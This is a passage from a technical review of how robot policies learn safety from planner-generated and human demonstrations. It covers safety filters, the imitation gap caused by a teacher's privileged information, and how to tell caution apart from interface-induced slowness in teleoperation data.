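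Both datasets therefore contain much human skill in gripping, but most of the precautions in the glass example involve the path, which the planner chooses. An operator could add a key pose that moves the glass around the hand, but the poses are fixed relative to the object being handled, so the detour would not move with the hand when the program rearranged the scene.

Screening by people is the only step that could restore tacit caution, because a screener who felt uneasy about a run could reject it without being able to say why. But Cui and colleagues gave their screeners a narrower job, and the low rejection rate is what one would expect if the screeners stuck to it and the planner rarely broke a stated constraint.

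### How the trained policies behaved

Planner-generated safety data seems to teach robots a good deal about avoiding collisions. Cui and colleagues trained Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model on demonstrations without safety-critical obstacles, and it collided in 60.3 per cent of test runs. After training on the full safety dataset, it collided in 10.0 per cent of runs in the hardest hand-avoidance tests. The two figures may come from different scenes, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

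The model also seems to have learned to react to obstacles rather than just repeat detours. When the researchers removed every obstacle from the clutter tasks, the arm took a direct path to its target, even though its training data was full of curved paths.

When the number of demonstrations per task rose from 50 to 500, π0.5's collision rate fell from 12.7 to 10.0 per cent and its success rate rose from 48.9 to 51.3 per cent. The benchmark usually uses ten trials on each of five tasks with three random seeds. Under that protocol, the fall in collisions would be about four runs in 150, which could easily be chance. A second model, OpenVLA-OFT, had a larger fall in its collision rate, from 20.0 to 11.7 per cent, which makes a real benefit more likely.

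Even with 500 demonstrations per task, π0.5 failed in nearly half of these tests, and about four in five of the failures involved no collision. Cui and colleagues reviewed failed runs qualitatively and found robots that halted needlessly, swung back and forth until time ran out, or picked up the wrong object. They attribute the halting to a lack of consistency in the model's movements over time, although it can look like caution and would pass a test that counted only collisions.

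Peng and colleagues trained a separate copy of each of four models for every task family. The table shows results for the standard scenes, with the untrained model's figure first. GR00T N1.6 has no untrained figure because it could not control this arm without training.

| Model | Completed the task safely | Touched a task object | Engaged violation rate | Successes that broke a rule, after training |
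|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 0.3% → 29.8% | 41% → 84% | 54% → 21% | 6% |
| π0 | 0.2% → 27.0% | 56% → 96% | 30% → 25% | 16% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 15.5% after training | 87% after training | 32% after training | 21% |
| SmolVLA | 0% → 7.5% | 33% → 89% | 51% → 42% | 21% |

In runs where they touched something, all three models with a figure from before training became safer after it. But the share of all π0 runs with a violation rose from 16.7 to 23.8 per cent, because π0 touched objects far more often after training.

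The averages also depend heavily on one family, Clutter. In simulation, no model broke a rule in Clutter, and 132 of π0.5's 179 safe completions came from that family. Across the other five families, π0.5 completed the task safely in 47 of 435 runs, or 11 per cent, and it broke a rule in 12 of its 59 successful runs.

In every Lid demonstration, the robot put the lid on before lifting the container. Yet π0 broke this specification in 9 of its 11 successful runs and GR00T N1.6 in all 8, while π0.5 did so in only 1 of 10. All three models learned from the same demonstrations, so the differences must come from the models and how the researchers trained them, or from chance, which is possible with counts this small.

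Peng and colleagues tested the effect of adding demonstrations on two task families, and the harder one, Cabinet, remained unsolved. In Clutter, going from 8 to 40 demonstrations per task raised π0.5's safe completions from 64 to 80 per cent. In Cabinet, the engaged violation rate was 35 per cent with 8 demonstrations, 32 with 20, 42 with 32 and 30 with 40, and safe completions never exceeded 4 in 105 runs. The researchers suggest that the model may need different examples, such as near-failures and recoveries, which their filtered dataset was not designed to supply.

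Adding the safety rule to the robot's instructions in plain English, during both training and testing, lowered the engaged violation rate in the Jar family for all three models tested. In the Stack family it raised the rate for two of the three, so spelling out the rule is not a reliable fix.

The group then compared simulation with a physical arm in 12 matched conditions, running each one 30 times in simulation and 30 times on the arm. The correlation between simulated and physical results was 0.91 for success rates but only 0.09 for violation rates. In Clutter, when the researchers changed the target's appearance or moved the objects, the three models broke no rules in 90 simulated runs but broke them in 53 of 90 physical runs.

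Part of this gap may come from the scoring. The monitor needs exact information from the simulator, so a human operator judged the physical runs and may have counted events that the monitor's loose thresholds allow. Real objects may also topple more easily than simulated ones, and the physical scenes matched the simulated ones only approximately. Whatever the cause, a low violation rate in the simulator was little evidence of a low rate on the real arm. The same simulator and monitor selected the training data, so some demonstrations that passed might have been unsafe on hardware.

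### What a filter cannot catch

A filter guarantees that the runs it keeps satisfy the stated rules, but those runs may still lack precautions the rules don't cover. It can also only choose among the runs it receives. If none of a planner's 500 candidate runs slows down near a hand, no filter can select one that does.

Both groups' filters would accept the full glass that passes close to someone's fingers, as long as it stayed level and did not spill. Peng and colleagues present using one monitor for both training and testing as a strength, though any gap in the rules then affects both. They acknowledge that "safe" in their results means only that the robot broke no encoded rule.

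*SafeCasa* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers some direct evidence that such gaps matter. A preliminary comparison in the paper found substantial disagreement between safety checks based on simulator signals and the judgments of people who watched the runs. In one example, a collision is plain on video but hard to detect from the recorded movement. The disagreement does not prove that the people were right, and some of it could come from badly chosen thresholds that a developer could correct.

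Developers can easily add a missing precaution once somebody thinks of it. In a test on a real robot arm, Cui and colleagues added a program that adjusts the policy's actions to keep a set distance from obstacles. The arm knocked over a bottle on its way to a plate without the program, but went around the bottle with it. This was only one demonstration, but it shows that a planner-trained policy can have a safety margin if someone specifies one.

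### Why the planner may not be to blame

Neither group reports a policy trained on teleoperated demonstrations of the same tasks. Peng and colleagues built a teleoperation system that uses the same simulated scenes, cameras and monitor as the planner, but they collected their 8,000 demonstrations with the automated pipeline and trained every policy on those. Their results therefore cannot show whether human demonstrations would have produced fewer violations.

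There is also reason to doubt that precautions missing from the demonstrations caused most of the counted violations. Every training demonstration obeyed the rules, so a robot that lifts an uncapped container has failed to reproduce a precaution that the planner always followed. The cause might be poor perception, small errors that build up over a long task, or too little training, and any of these could also affect a policy trained on human demonstrations.

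The planner could still contribute to collisions indirectly. If it moves the arm within one centimetre of an obstacle, and the trained policy is typically off by two centimetres, the policy will sometimes hit the obstacle even though the planner never did. A person who habitually leaves ten centimetres would have given the policy room for error. But human operators sometimes hit things too, and a policy can copy that as well.

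### Other ways to build a safety dataset

Both planner datasets consist of safe successes. Kim and colleagues instead collected all four combinations of success or failure with safe or unsafe behaviour. They took most of their safe successes from existing recordings of human teleoperation and turned some of them into accidents. To make the robot drop an object, they moved the gripper-opening command earlier or weakened the grasp. To cause a collision, they placed an obstacle in the arm's path. People also recorded some collisions and safe failures with a virtual-reality controller.

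The group used the resulting 1,115 runs to train AI models to judge safety from video, not to train a robot policy. To test these models on accidents nobody had staged, the researchers had two annotators watch 600 runs by an existing policy. The annotators flagged 80 runs as ambiguous or hard to classify, and the researchers set those aside. The policy completed the task in 399 of the remaining 520 runs, and the annotators judged 41 of those 399 unsafe. Each annotator covered different tasks, so the study does not measure how often two people would agree about the same run.

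Staged accidents were an imperfect substitute for natural ones. Developers who stage accidents have to guess which kinds will matter, much as they do when they write rules. Early release of the object accounted for 38 per cent of the staged unsafe runs used for training but only 6 per cent of the policy's own unsafe runs. One judge, LLaVA-v1.5, improved its average score across safe and unsafe cases from 64 to 80 per cent on held-out staged runs, but only from 65 to 67 per cent on the policy's runs. Another judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, gained much more on the policy's runs, but it had started by missing every unsafe one.

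In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) placed a wine bottle, a milk carton and a book where the policy π0.5 was likely to hit them. They recorded 5,000 runs, of which 88.6 per cent contained at least one violation. The data would be a poor source of behaviour to copy, but they used it to test whether AI models can recognise unsafe situations. The recordings include the robot's distance from each obstacle at every step, so a researcher who later decided to require a minimum distance could relabel the runs without repeating them. They do not include contact forces, so a limit on force would be harder to add later.

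Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, replaced rules for each task with a general measure of damage. Every object starts with a health of 100 and loses health when force, heat, cold or liquid exceeds what it can stand. For force, the loss in one time step is

d = Λ · max(αF₁ + βF₂ − E, 0).

F₁ is the contact force along the direction of the object's acceleration, as in a knock, and F₂ is the rest of the contact force, as in a squeeze. The weights α and β reflect how sensitive the object is to each, E is the load it can bear, and Λ is how fast it breaks beyond that load. For example, an egg with α = β = 1, E = 10 and Λ = 2 would take no damage from a squeeze of 9, but would lose 2 × (15 − 10) = 10 points at every step from a squeeze of 15.

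This measure would register a crushing grip on a glass even without a written rule about glasses, although people still have to set the numbers for each object. It would not register the glass passing close to someone's fingers, because a near miss does no damage.

Balaji and colleagues used human teleoperators for their demonstrations and found that their runs became significantly safer on several tasks when the screen showed damage as it happened. The operators had evidently been causing avoidable harm, so using human operators does not guarantee safe demonstrations.

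## Planners that know what the learner cannot see

The planner behind Cui and colleagues' dataset received the exact position of every obstacle from the simulator, while the models trained on its paths had to work from camera images. Researchers use the term "privileged information" for facts that the demonstrator can use but the learner cannot observe. Privileged information does little harm when the cameras show the same obstacle clearly, but it matters a great deal when something is hidden. People take many precautions because they don't know what is out of sight. A driver slows beside a parked van in case somebody is behind it, and a warehouse worker looks round a stack of boxes before pushing a trolley past. A planner that can look up what is behind the van doesn't need to slow down or look, so its demonstrations lack these precautions even when it works perfectly.

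### The learner copies an average

Let o be what the learner observes at some moment, and s the full state of the scene, including the parts the learner cannot see. Several states can produce the same observation. Write P(s | o) for how often each state lies behind observation o in the training data, and π_T(a | s) for the probability that the planner takes action a in state s. For this one observation, behaviour cloning picks the policy π that maximises

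Σₛ P(s | o) Σₐ π_T(a | s) log π(a | o).

The last factor depends on o but not on s, because the learner has only o to go on. The sum over states can therefore move inside, which gives

Σₐ π̄(a | o) log π(a | o), where π̄(a | o) = Σₛ P(s | o) π_T(a | s).

This expression is largest when π = π̄, so the best possible clone takes each action as often as the planner did, averaged over all the states the learner cannot tell apart.

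Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call this result policy averaging and the difference between the teacher's policy and the student's the imitation gap. A careful driver would instead choose the action that minimises Σₛ P(s | o) C(s, a), where C(s, a) is the cost of taking action a in state s. The clone's formula has no cost term. If the planner does the same thing in every state consistent with o, the clone can copy it exactly. If the planner's actions differ between those states, the average may be close to the best action or far from it.

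More data will not help. *Look Before You LEAP* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) splits the learner's error into a fitting error, which better training can reduce, and an "observation residual", which remains until the learner gets a better view. More advice from the planner does not help either. In the DAgger method, the learner acts and the expert labels each state the learner reaches with the action the expert would have taken. *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs* (Warrington, Lavington and colleagues, 2020) proved that this kind of training also leads to the averaged policy when the expert has information the learner lacks.

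### A parked van

Suppose a car approaches a parked van, and in 2 per cent of the recordings a pedestrian behind the van is about to step out. The planner drives at 20 km/h when the pedestrian is there and at 50 km/h otherwise. The camera image is the same in both cases until the pedestrian appears, and by then a car travelling at 50 km/h cannot stop in time.

The clone will drive at 50 km/h with probability 0.98 and at 20 km/h with probability 0.02, but it will not choose 20 on the right occasions. Its average speed is 0.98 × 50 + 0.02 × 20 = 49.4 km/h. A policy trained to predict a single speed by minimising squared error would drive at 49.4 km/h every time.

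Suppose the penalty for hitting the pedestrian is 1,000 at 50 km/h and 100 at 30 km/h, and driving at 30 km/h adds a delay penalty of 5 whether or not anyone is there.

| Speed past the van | Cost if nobody is there | Cost if somebody is | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 0 | 1,000 | 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 |
| 30 km/h | 5 | 105 | 5 + 0.02 × 100 = 7 |

Driving at 30 incurs about a third of the penalty, but no demonstration includes it. The planner always has information about whether anyone is there, and 30 is a sensible speed only for a driver who doesn't.

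The clone's average speed falls as pedestrians appear more often, but far too slowly. With these penalties, 30 is the better speed once the chance of a pedestrian exceeds about 1 in 180. The clone's average would fall to 30 only if a pedestrian were present in two-thirds of the recordings. Making the collision penalty ten times as large would not change the clone.

A developer could easily miss the problem. Every recording would pass a safety filter, because the planner never hits anyone. The training score would look excellent too, because the best possible clone has an average log-probability of about −0.1 at the van, where perfect prediction would score 0. But the planner has always slowed down before a pedestrian comes into view, so the recordings never show one appearing when the car is travelling at 50, and the clone has no example to copy when it most needs to brake.

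The facts hidden from the learner can also be future events. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation*, a 2026 review, includes an experiment on scheduling patients of two priority levels in which one expert could see future arrivals. That expert did not need to keep appointments free in case an urgent patient turned up. The review concludes that the mismatch between what the expert and the learner can see degrades the learned policy, however well it learns.

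### Experiments on the imitation gap

Researchers noticed the effect before they had a theory of it. In *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017), robots that learned from images by imitating an expert with full knowledge of the scene improved quickly and then levelled off. Robots that learned by trial and error eventually overtook them. The trial-and-error robots also benefited from the hidden information, but only through a "critic", a separate network that scores actions during training. The critic can use a hidden object's position to score how well an action turned out without teaching the robot to act as if it could see the object.

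Weihs and colleagues made the problem explicit with a game called Poisoned Doors. In the four-door version, one door has a reward of 1 but opens only with a code that the player has to find by trial and error. The other three open freely. One of them has a reward of 2 and the other two have a reward of −2, and their positions change every time. The teacher knows which door has the reward of 2 and always opens it. A student that copies the teacher opens one of the three free doors at random, for an average reward of (2 − 2 − 2) / 3, or about −0.67. The safe choice is to work out the code, which the teacher never does.

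Their remedy, ADVISOR, trains a second network only to imitate the teacher from what the student can observe. The student imitates the teacher where this network reproduces the teacher's action. Where the network fails, the teacher is probably using something the student cannot see, so the student learns from rewards instead. The weight on imitation is e^(−αd), where d is the distance between the teacher's action probabilities and the second network's, and α sets how quickly the weight falls as d grows. On Poisoned Doors, imitation alone scored −0.59 and ADVISOR scored 1, the best possible score without knowing what is behind each door.

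The group also varied how much more the teacher could see. In a grid world with a hidden goal, students did nearly as well as possible when their teacher could see only as far as they could, but much worse when the teacher could see even slightly farther. The largest gaps did not always produce the worst students, so the size of the gap only roughly predicts how poorly students do.

Some of the more realistic tests showed the same pattern. When a simulated robot had to find an object in an apartment, imitation alone succeeded in 13.6 per cent of searches, trial and error in 31.6 per cent and ADVISOR in 29.9 per cent. When the robot was told the coordinates of its destination, and so had less to search for, imitation alone succeeded in 76.7 per cent of attempts, trial and error in 79.0 per cent and ADVISOR in 88.2 per cent.

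Warrington and colleagues studied imitation in two games where the expert knows where a hazard is and the learner does not. In Frozen Lake, each move loses 2 points, reaching the goal gains 20, and stepping on weak ice loses 100. The expert walks straight across the lake and avoids the weak ice. The learner also learns to walk across, but it cannot see the weak ice and scores −26.6 on average. Going around the lake would have scored 4. In Tiger Door, the learner can make a detour to press a button that reveals the hazard. The expert never presses the button, so the learner doesn't either. The learner averages −54, when it could have scored 2.

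They also built a scene in CARLA, a driving simulator, much like the one with the parked van. In half of the trials, a child runs out from behind a parked truck. A hand-written expert slows as it approaches the truck if a child is there and otherwise drives at the speed limit. A policy that imitated this expert from camera images often hit the child.

The remedy in this case, A2D, adjusts the expert after each round of imitation to increase the reward that the learner would earn by copying it. The expert gives up some of its advantage and begins to act as though it could not see the child, because the learner can usefully copy only that behaviour. In the truck scene, the A2D learner avoided collisions and earned a higher reward than the imitating policy.

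*Leveraging Fully Observable Policies for Learning under Partial Observability* (2022) points out that A2D needs an expert that the algorithm can retrain. ADVISOR, by contrast, works with a fixed one. Both methods need a reward that penalizes accidents. If nobody has set a penalty for passing close to a hand, neither method will teach a robot to keep its distance. Researchers are still working on teachers that students can follow. *RAIL* (2026), for example, tests a way of training such teachers in environments where copying an unconstrained teacher does not work.

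Most of these environments were built to demonstrate the gap, so they show that it can be severe but not how much it matters in ordinary training.

### LEAD: a driving expert changed to suit its learner

The best evidence on that point comes from *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025), which used an established driving benchmark and a strong existing learner, TransFuser v5. TransFuser v5 drives from cameras and lidar, a laser range sensor. It had previously learned from PDM-Lite, a rule-based expert in the CARLA simulator. PDM-Lite plans its route on a map of the lanes. It predicts collisions from the exact position and motion of every other road user, and brakes when it predicts one.

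Nguyen and colleagues distinguish two ways such an expert has too much information. Visibility asymmetry means the expert reacts to things outside the learner's view, such as a pedestrian behind another vehicle. Uncertainty asymmetry concerns things both can see but only the expert can measure exactly. An expert that has an oncoming car's precise speed can safely turn through a narrow gap in traffic, but a learner that copies the turn may cause a crash if it slightly misjudges the speed.

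The group made six changes to the expert's rules.

| Asymmetry | Change to the expert | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Ignores road users outside the learner's camera view, allowing for their size, the weather and the time of day | The learner cannot see what the expert is reacting to |
| Visibility | Considers only traffic lights in the camera's view | Same |
| Visibility | Drives no faster than the posted limit or the usual speed of nearby traffic, whichever is lower | The learner is not told the limit and sees signs only intermittently |
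| Uncertainty | Brakes for visible hazards nearby, as well as for predicted collisions | The learner cannot measure speed and acceleration precisely |
| Uncertainty | Drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain | The learner's perception is less reliable |
| Uncertainty | Treats oncoming vehicles as larger than they are when turning across traffic without a protected signal | The extra margin allows for errors in predicting their motion |

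The researchers then trained the same learner on the same amount of data from the same places, once for each expert. They measured the driving score, which is the share of the route completed multiplied by a safety factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with every infraction. Longest6 v2 has 36 routes of about two kilometres, and Bench2Drive has 220 routes of about 150 metres.

| Driver | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
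|---|---|---|
| Learner trained on the original expert | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Learner trained on the changed expert | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Original expert | 73 | 97.0 |
| Changed expert | 73 | 96.8 |

The learner's score on the long routes rose by half, although the new expert scored no higher than the old one. Each learner's score is an average over three training runs, and the gain on the long routes is much larger than the variation between them. The gain on the short routes is small, partly because the learner already scored well there and short routes give it fewer chances to go wrong.

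On Longest6 v2, the changed expert reached the same overall score as before while completing less of the route, an average of 93 per cent instead of 100 per cent, so it must have lost fewer points to infractions. On Bench2Drive, it finished 96.6 per cent of routes without any infraction, up from 92.3 per cent. Some of the learner's gain may therefore come from copying an expert that broke fewer rules, regardless of what that expert could see.

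The comparison also tests all six changes together, so it cannot show whether visibility or uncertainty mattered more. A researcher could separate the effect of caution from that of shared information by adding a third expert that drives equally slowly but still reacts to hidden pedestrians.

Even with the better demonstrations, the learner had closed less than a quarter of the gap to its expert on the long routes. Changing how the model receives its route raised the score from 34 to 42 on the same benchmark, and a larger dataset, a bigger network and a different set of sensors raised it to 62. The group attributes most of the remaining gap to general weaknesses of behaviour cloning, such as small errors that build up. Privileged information is therefore one of several reasons this learner drove worse than its expert, but it was a large one, and it could be fixed without changing the learner.

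### Looking before acting

A driver can respond to a hidden hazard by slowing down, but a robot can often do better by moving its camera to look. A teacher with privileged information never needs to look, so its demonstrations are especially likely to omit this precaution.

In one grid world from *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026), the teacher sees all eight surrounding squares, while the student sees only the three in front of it. The teacher reaches the goal fastest by moving straight to it without turning. The student has to turn often to avoid walking into obstacles at its side, but the teacher's route gives it no example of turning.

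*Racing the Clock* (Meher, He and colleagues, 2026) compared teachers for a robot that searches simulated homes for objects, such as chairs, within a fixed number of steps. One expert knew every target's location and only had to plan a route between them. Another knew what it had seen so far and which kinds of room usually contain such objects, but not what was in rooms it hadn't entered. Both experts trained copies of the same model on matched scenes and the same number of examples. The table shows the percentage of reachable targets found.

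| Searcher | 150 steps | 400 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert told every location | 91.3 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Expert that had to search | 45.7 | 91.6 | 98.0 |
| Student of the expert told every location | 28.3 | 45.0 | 65.5 |
| Student of the expert that had to search | 31.6 | 58.0 | 72.7 |

The expert that was worse at searching produced the better student at every step limit, and the difference is clearest at 400 steps. Each student's figure is uncertain by about seven percentage points either way, which is about the size of the difference at 2,000 steps and twice the difference at 150. Meher and colleagues caution that the experts also differed in how they planned and moved, so hidden information may not explain the whole result. A third expert, which explored the nearest unseen areas, gives mixed evidence. Its student did slightly better than the all-knowing expert's student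 at 2,000 steps, but worse at 150 and 800.

Unlike these students, the vision-language models in Dai and colleagues' study began with a habit of looking that training could remove. These models answer questions about images and can zoom in on part of a picture. In the training method studied, a teacher receives an enlarged crop showing the relevant detail, and a student learns to give the same answers from the full image. The detail typically takes up 1.1 per cent of the student's image and 68 per cent of the teacher's.

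Before this training, a four-billion-parameter model used its zoom tool on every question. Afterwards, four published versions of the model used it on 7 to 59 per cent of questions. They also agreed with false statements about images 14 to 28 percentage points more often than the original, and were much less likely to decline to answer when the researchers masked the relevant detail. The students had copied the confidence of a teacher that had access to the answer. When the researchers forced a student to zoom, it could still find the right place, so the training had reduced how often it used the tool but not its ability to use it.

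Dai and colleagues repaired much of the damage by separately training the model to decide when to zoom. Their method rewards the model for zooming in on the region the teacher was shown, and teaches it to zoom more readily on questions it tends to get wrong without zooming. The retrained model kept 87 per cent of the original's zoom calls and agreed with fewer false statements than the four published versions. The method works because the teacher's crop comes from the student's own image, so the student can get the same view with one zoom. If a van blocks a robot's view, zooming won't reveal what is behind it, though the robot can sometimes move to where it can see past the van.

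### When memory fills the gap

Hidden information does less damage when the learner can work it out from what it saw earlier. In *Prompt-responsive Object Retrieval with Memory-augmented Student-Teacher Learning*, Mosbach and Behnke (2025) trained a robot hand to pick objects out of clutter by imitating a teacher that had the target's exact position. The student received only imperfect detections, and the target sometimes dropped out of view, but the student could estimate where the object was from its memory of recent detections.

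In *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*, Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues (2026) measured how close such a student can come to its teacher. Their robot arm blocks its own camera while it pushes objects aside to make room for a gripper. The teacher always has the position of every object. The student gets one clear view at the start, a prediction of how the teacher would proceed from there, a memory, and whatever the camera still captures.

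In 511 simulated scenes, the teacher succeeded in 96.7 per cent and the student in 90.7 per cent. Removing the student's memory lowered its rate to 85.8 per cent. The student succeeded in 66.7 per cent of scenes when trained only on states the teacher had visited, and in 87.8 per cent when trained on the same number of labels for states it had reached itself. This doesn't contradict the proof that DAgger leads to the averaged policy. DAgger gives the student examples of what to do in unfamiliar situations, and here the lack of such examples was a bigger problem than the missing information.

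On a real arm, the teacher could get its complete view only by pulling the arm back to clear the camera's view, which it did 16.8 times per trial. It succeeded in 95 per cent of 40 trials and took 193 seconds on average. The student succeeded in 90 per cent without pulling back to look while it was pushing, and took 67 seconds. So demonstrations can omit a precaution without much loss if the learner has another way to get the information.

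Some loss remained. In simulation, the student pushed an object out of the work area in 7.2 per cent of scenes, against 3.3 per cent for the teacher. The student also never learned to stop, or to pull the arm back when its picture of the scene had become unreliable. Boyalakuntla and colleagues say an important next step is deciding when to look again. Memory cannot help with something the robot has never seen. The arm started with a complete view, but the driver approaching the van has never seen behind it.

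### Writing the caution back in

A planner that optimises only its own performance will omit precautions against things it already knows about. The LEAD expert shows that engineers can restore many of these precautions with simple rules, such as slowing down in heavy rain, without collecting human driving data. Once somebody had noticed that the expert depended on information the learner lacked, a programmer could state the missing caution explicitly.

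Hiding information from the planner is not always enough. If an engineer stops the planner from seeing the pedestrian behind the van but changes nothing else, the planner will treat the road as clear and drive at 50 every time. The learner can now copy it exactly, at the same expected cost of 20. This helps somewhat, because the planner will brake hard when the pedestrian appears and the learner can copy that. But the planner will slow down in advance only if it also has estimates of how often people stand behind vans and of the cost of a collision. Given the 2 per cent figure and the costs in the table, it would choose 30 over 50 every time, and the learner would do the same.

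In Meher and colleagues' study, the expert that had to search worked on this principle, using records from other homes to estimate what an unseen room might contain. In LEAD, by contrast, the visibility changes mostly hide things from the expert, and the uncertainty changes make it more cautious. None of the six listed changes is a rule to slow down wherever somebody might be hidden. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their approach needs tuning for each domain. A kitchen robot would need its own list of changes, covering cupboard doors, steam and people reaching from behind.

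Engineers therefore still have to think of each kind of hidden hazard, as they do when writing any other script. But they can search systematically for this kind of omission, which they can't do for most tacit caution. They can list every input to the planner, check which ones the learner can observe, and look for scenes where the planner acts differently even though the learner's observations are the same.

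### People can know too much as well

A human driver who sees only what the car's cameras see has no privileged information. Weihs and colleagues mention a person with exactly the same inputs as the student as one possible teacher. If such a driver passes every parked van at 30 km/h, averaging the demonstrations does no harm because the speeds are all the same. This is the clearest advantage of human demonstrations over those of an all-knowing planner, but it depends on the driver being careful, since a clone trained on a driver who passes every van at 50 km/h will learn to do the same.

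Robot operators often see more than the robot does. A tall cereal box may hide a person's hand from the robot's camera but not from an operator standing beside the table, who moves the glass in a wide arc only when the hand is there. The policy can then learn only to be careful at random, as with the scraping chair that the robot could not hear. Operators may also remember what happened before the recording started, or know what a colleague at the table is about to do.

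The problem is usually smaller with human demonstrators than with a planner, because a person standing behind the camera cannot see through the box either, and people seldom know anything to the millimetre. It is unclear how much smaller. Nguyen and colleagues studied only a rule-based expert in simulation and say it remains open whether similar principles apply to human demonstrations.

Developers can reduce the gap by having operators work only from the robot's own camera images, on a screen or in a headset. An operator who can't see behind the box then has to slow down or move the camera, and the recording will contain that precaution. But operators with a poorer view are likely to work more slowly and knock more things over, and some of those mistakes will end up in the data.

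## Speed, distance and force in human demonstrations

An operator working slowly because the view is poor looks much like a careful operator in the recordings. Human demonstrations can contain caution that a planner's path lacks, but they also contain the effects of awkward equipment, and developers who clean the data often remove both.

It helps to know what motion looks like without caution. A shortest path has no pace of its own, so a planner needs a separate rule for speed. One common rule is to make the motion as smooth as possible by minimising jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. For a straight movement of length L that lasts T seconds and starts and ends at rest, the smoothest motion has the speed

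v(t) = (L/T) · 30τ²(1 − τ)², where τ = t/T.

In the smoothest motion, speed peaks halfway, at 1.875 times the average. An arm that carries a glass 60 centimetres in two seconds this way averages 30 centimetres a second and reaches about 56 in the middle. If somebody's hand is resting beside the middle of the path, the arm passes it at top speed.

Tamar Flash and Neville Hogan found in 1985 that people's reaches follow roughly this curve when nothing is in the way. A smooth planner may therefore be able to produce much of what a human recording contains. Caution would show up where the person departs from the curve, for example by slowing down beside the hand or going around it.

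### Slowing down when errors are costly

*Understanding Whole-Body Robot Teleoperation Strategies Under Diverse Task Objectives and Constraints* (Lin, Chen and Huang, 2026) compares how people move under different demands. Eighteen participants, most with little experience with robots, controlled a two-armed wheeled robot using a virtual-reality headset and two hand controllers. After up to 30 minutes of training, each did four household tasks in random order.

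| Task | Demand |
|---|---|
| Put objects into pockets on a wall | None in particular |
| Deliver two medicine bottles | Finish within five minutes |
| Pour small blocks, standing in for water, into a mug | Avoid spills |
| Put laundry in a basket and move it to a table | Chat with the experimenter at the same time |

The researchers calculated speed from the hand controllers' recorded movements. Participants moved their hands significantly more slowly when pouring than in any other task. Those who relied more on the simple touchpad controls for the robot's base and torso made fewer errors when pouring.

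The same people used the same equipment throughout, so the equipment alone cannot explain the slower pouring. But pouring may be slower because tipping a bottle over a mug takes small movements, even if nobody minds a spill, while dropping a shirt into a basket allows large ones. The result is good evidence that operators adapt their speed to the task, but weaker evidence that they adapt it to possible harm, because spilling the blocks would not hurt anyone.

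Pauses followed a different pattern. Participants spent the largest share of time controlling nothing during the laundry task, when they were chatting. A developer who counted every pause as caution would have rated distracted operators as the most careful.

Software also provided some precautions. It halved the speed of the robot's base when an arm reached out too far or the torso was too high, and turned an on-screen map red when an obstacle came within 10 centimetres. Recordings from such a system partly reflect safety margins that a programmer chose, even though a person controlled the robot.

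### How much slowness comes from the interface

Equipment can slow people down a great deal. Six graduate students using a two-armed teleoperation system took 20 seconds on average to thread a cable tie when the system ran at 50 updates a second, and 33 seconds at 5 updates a second. Separating two plastic cups took them 10 seconds at the higher rate and 16 at the lower. Overall, the lower rate lengthened the tasks by 62 per cent. The danger was the same at both rates, so the extra time was not a response to it.

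Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) observed in *DemoSpeedup* that even operators with more than 100 hours of experience could not move a robot arm as fluently as their own hands. They blame the limited view, the missing sense of touch, equipment delays and the differences between a robot's body and a human one.

Handheld grippers are a useful comparison because the demonstrator moves the gripper directly, without a robot arm. In *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much demonstrators slowed down near a grasp or release in two large collections of demonstrations, one made with handheld grippers and one with robot arms. The table gives the typical speed near a grasp or release as a share of the speed far from one.

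| Distance along the path to the nearest grasp or release | Teleoperated | Handheld |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 cm | 45% | 67% |
| 6–10 cm | 68% | 84% |
| 12–16 cm | 84% | 98% |
| More than 16 cm | 100% (228 mm/s) | 100% (274 mm/s) |

Both groups slowed down close to objects, so some of the slowing comes from the task itself. Handheld demonstrators slowed to about two-thirds of their normal speed, and teleoperators to about two-thirds of that. The interface probably accounts for much of this difference. However, the collections cover different people and tasks, and some of the extra slowness may be sensible because a robot arm can do more damage than a handheld gripper. The figures cover only objects the demonstrator meant to handle, so they don't measure slowing near people.

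### Separating caution from clumsiness

A full glass is both riskier and harder to carry than an empty one, so comparing the two on the same equipment does not fully isolate the effect of caution. A researcher could instead have the same operators carry the same full glass over a plastic sheet and over an open laptop, so that only the stakes change. Everything should be in plain view, since people also slow down for hazards they cannot see.

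Suppose operators move at 20 centimetres a second over the sheet and 12 over the laptop, and a slower interface reduces these speeds to 10 and 6. Both speeds have halved, but the ratio of laptop speed to sheet speed, which is a measure of caution, is still 0.6. If the ratio rises towards 1 on the slower interface, the operators may already be moving so slowly that they see no need to slow down further over the laptop. The recordings would then show slow motion everywhere and give no sign of what the operators considered dangerous, which is what a policy most needs to learn.

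The researcher should also count spills. If the slower runs spill just as often, the slowness is not worth copying.

### Distance to people

A large set of human demonstrations already exists for robots that drive or walk among people. *Socially CompliAnt Navigation Dataset (SCAND)* (Karnan, Nair and colleagues, 2022) records four people steering two robots around a university campus in Texas, including on busy football days. Its 138 trips total 8.7 hours and 25 miles. The operators, two of whom co-wrote the paper, walked about two metres behind the robot and tried to drive considerately. The recordings include 34 trips with a street crossing, but only 6 with a blind corner and 6 in which the robot crossed a queue.

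Raj, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Social Robot Navigation*, used the recordings to measure how often an ordinary planner would have taken the same path as the person. At each moment, they gave the planner a goal 10 metres ahead on the human's route. The best of the four planners they tested had no special rules about people and matched the human path in just over 80 per cent of cases.

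This suggests that much considerate driving is just sensible route planning, which a synthetic demonstration can supply. But the result depends on what counts as a match. Raj and colleagues used the Hausdorff distance, which for a human path H and a planned path P is

d = max( max over h in H of the distance from h to P, max over p in P of the distance from p to H ).

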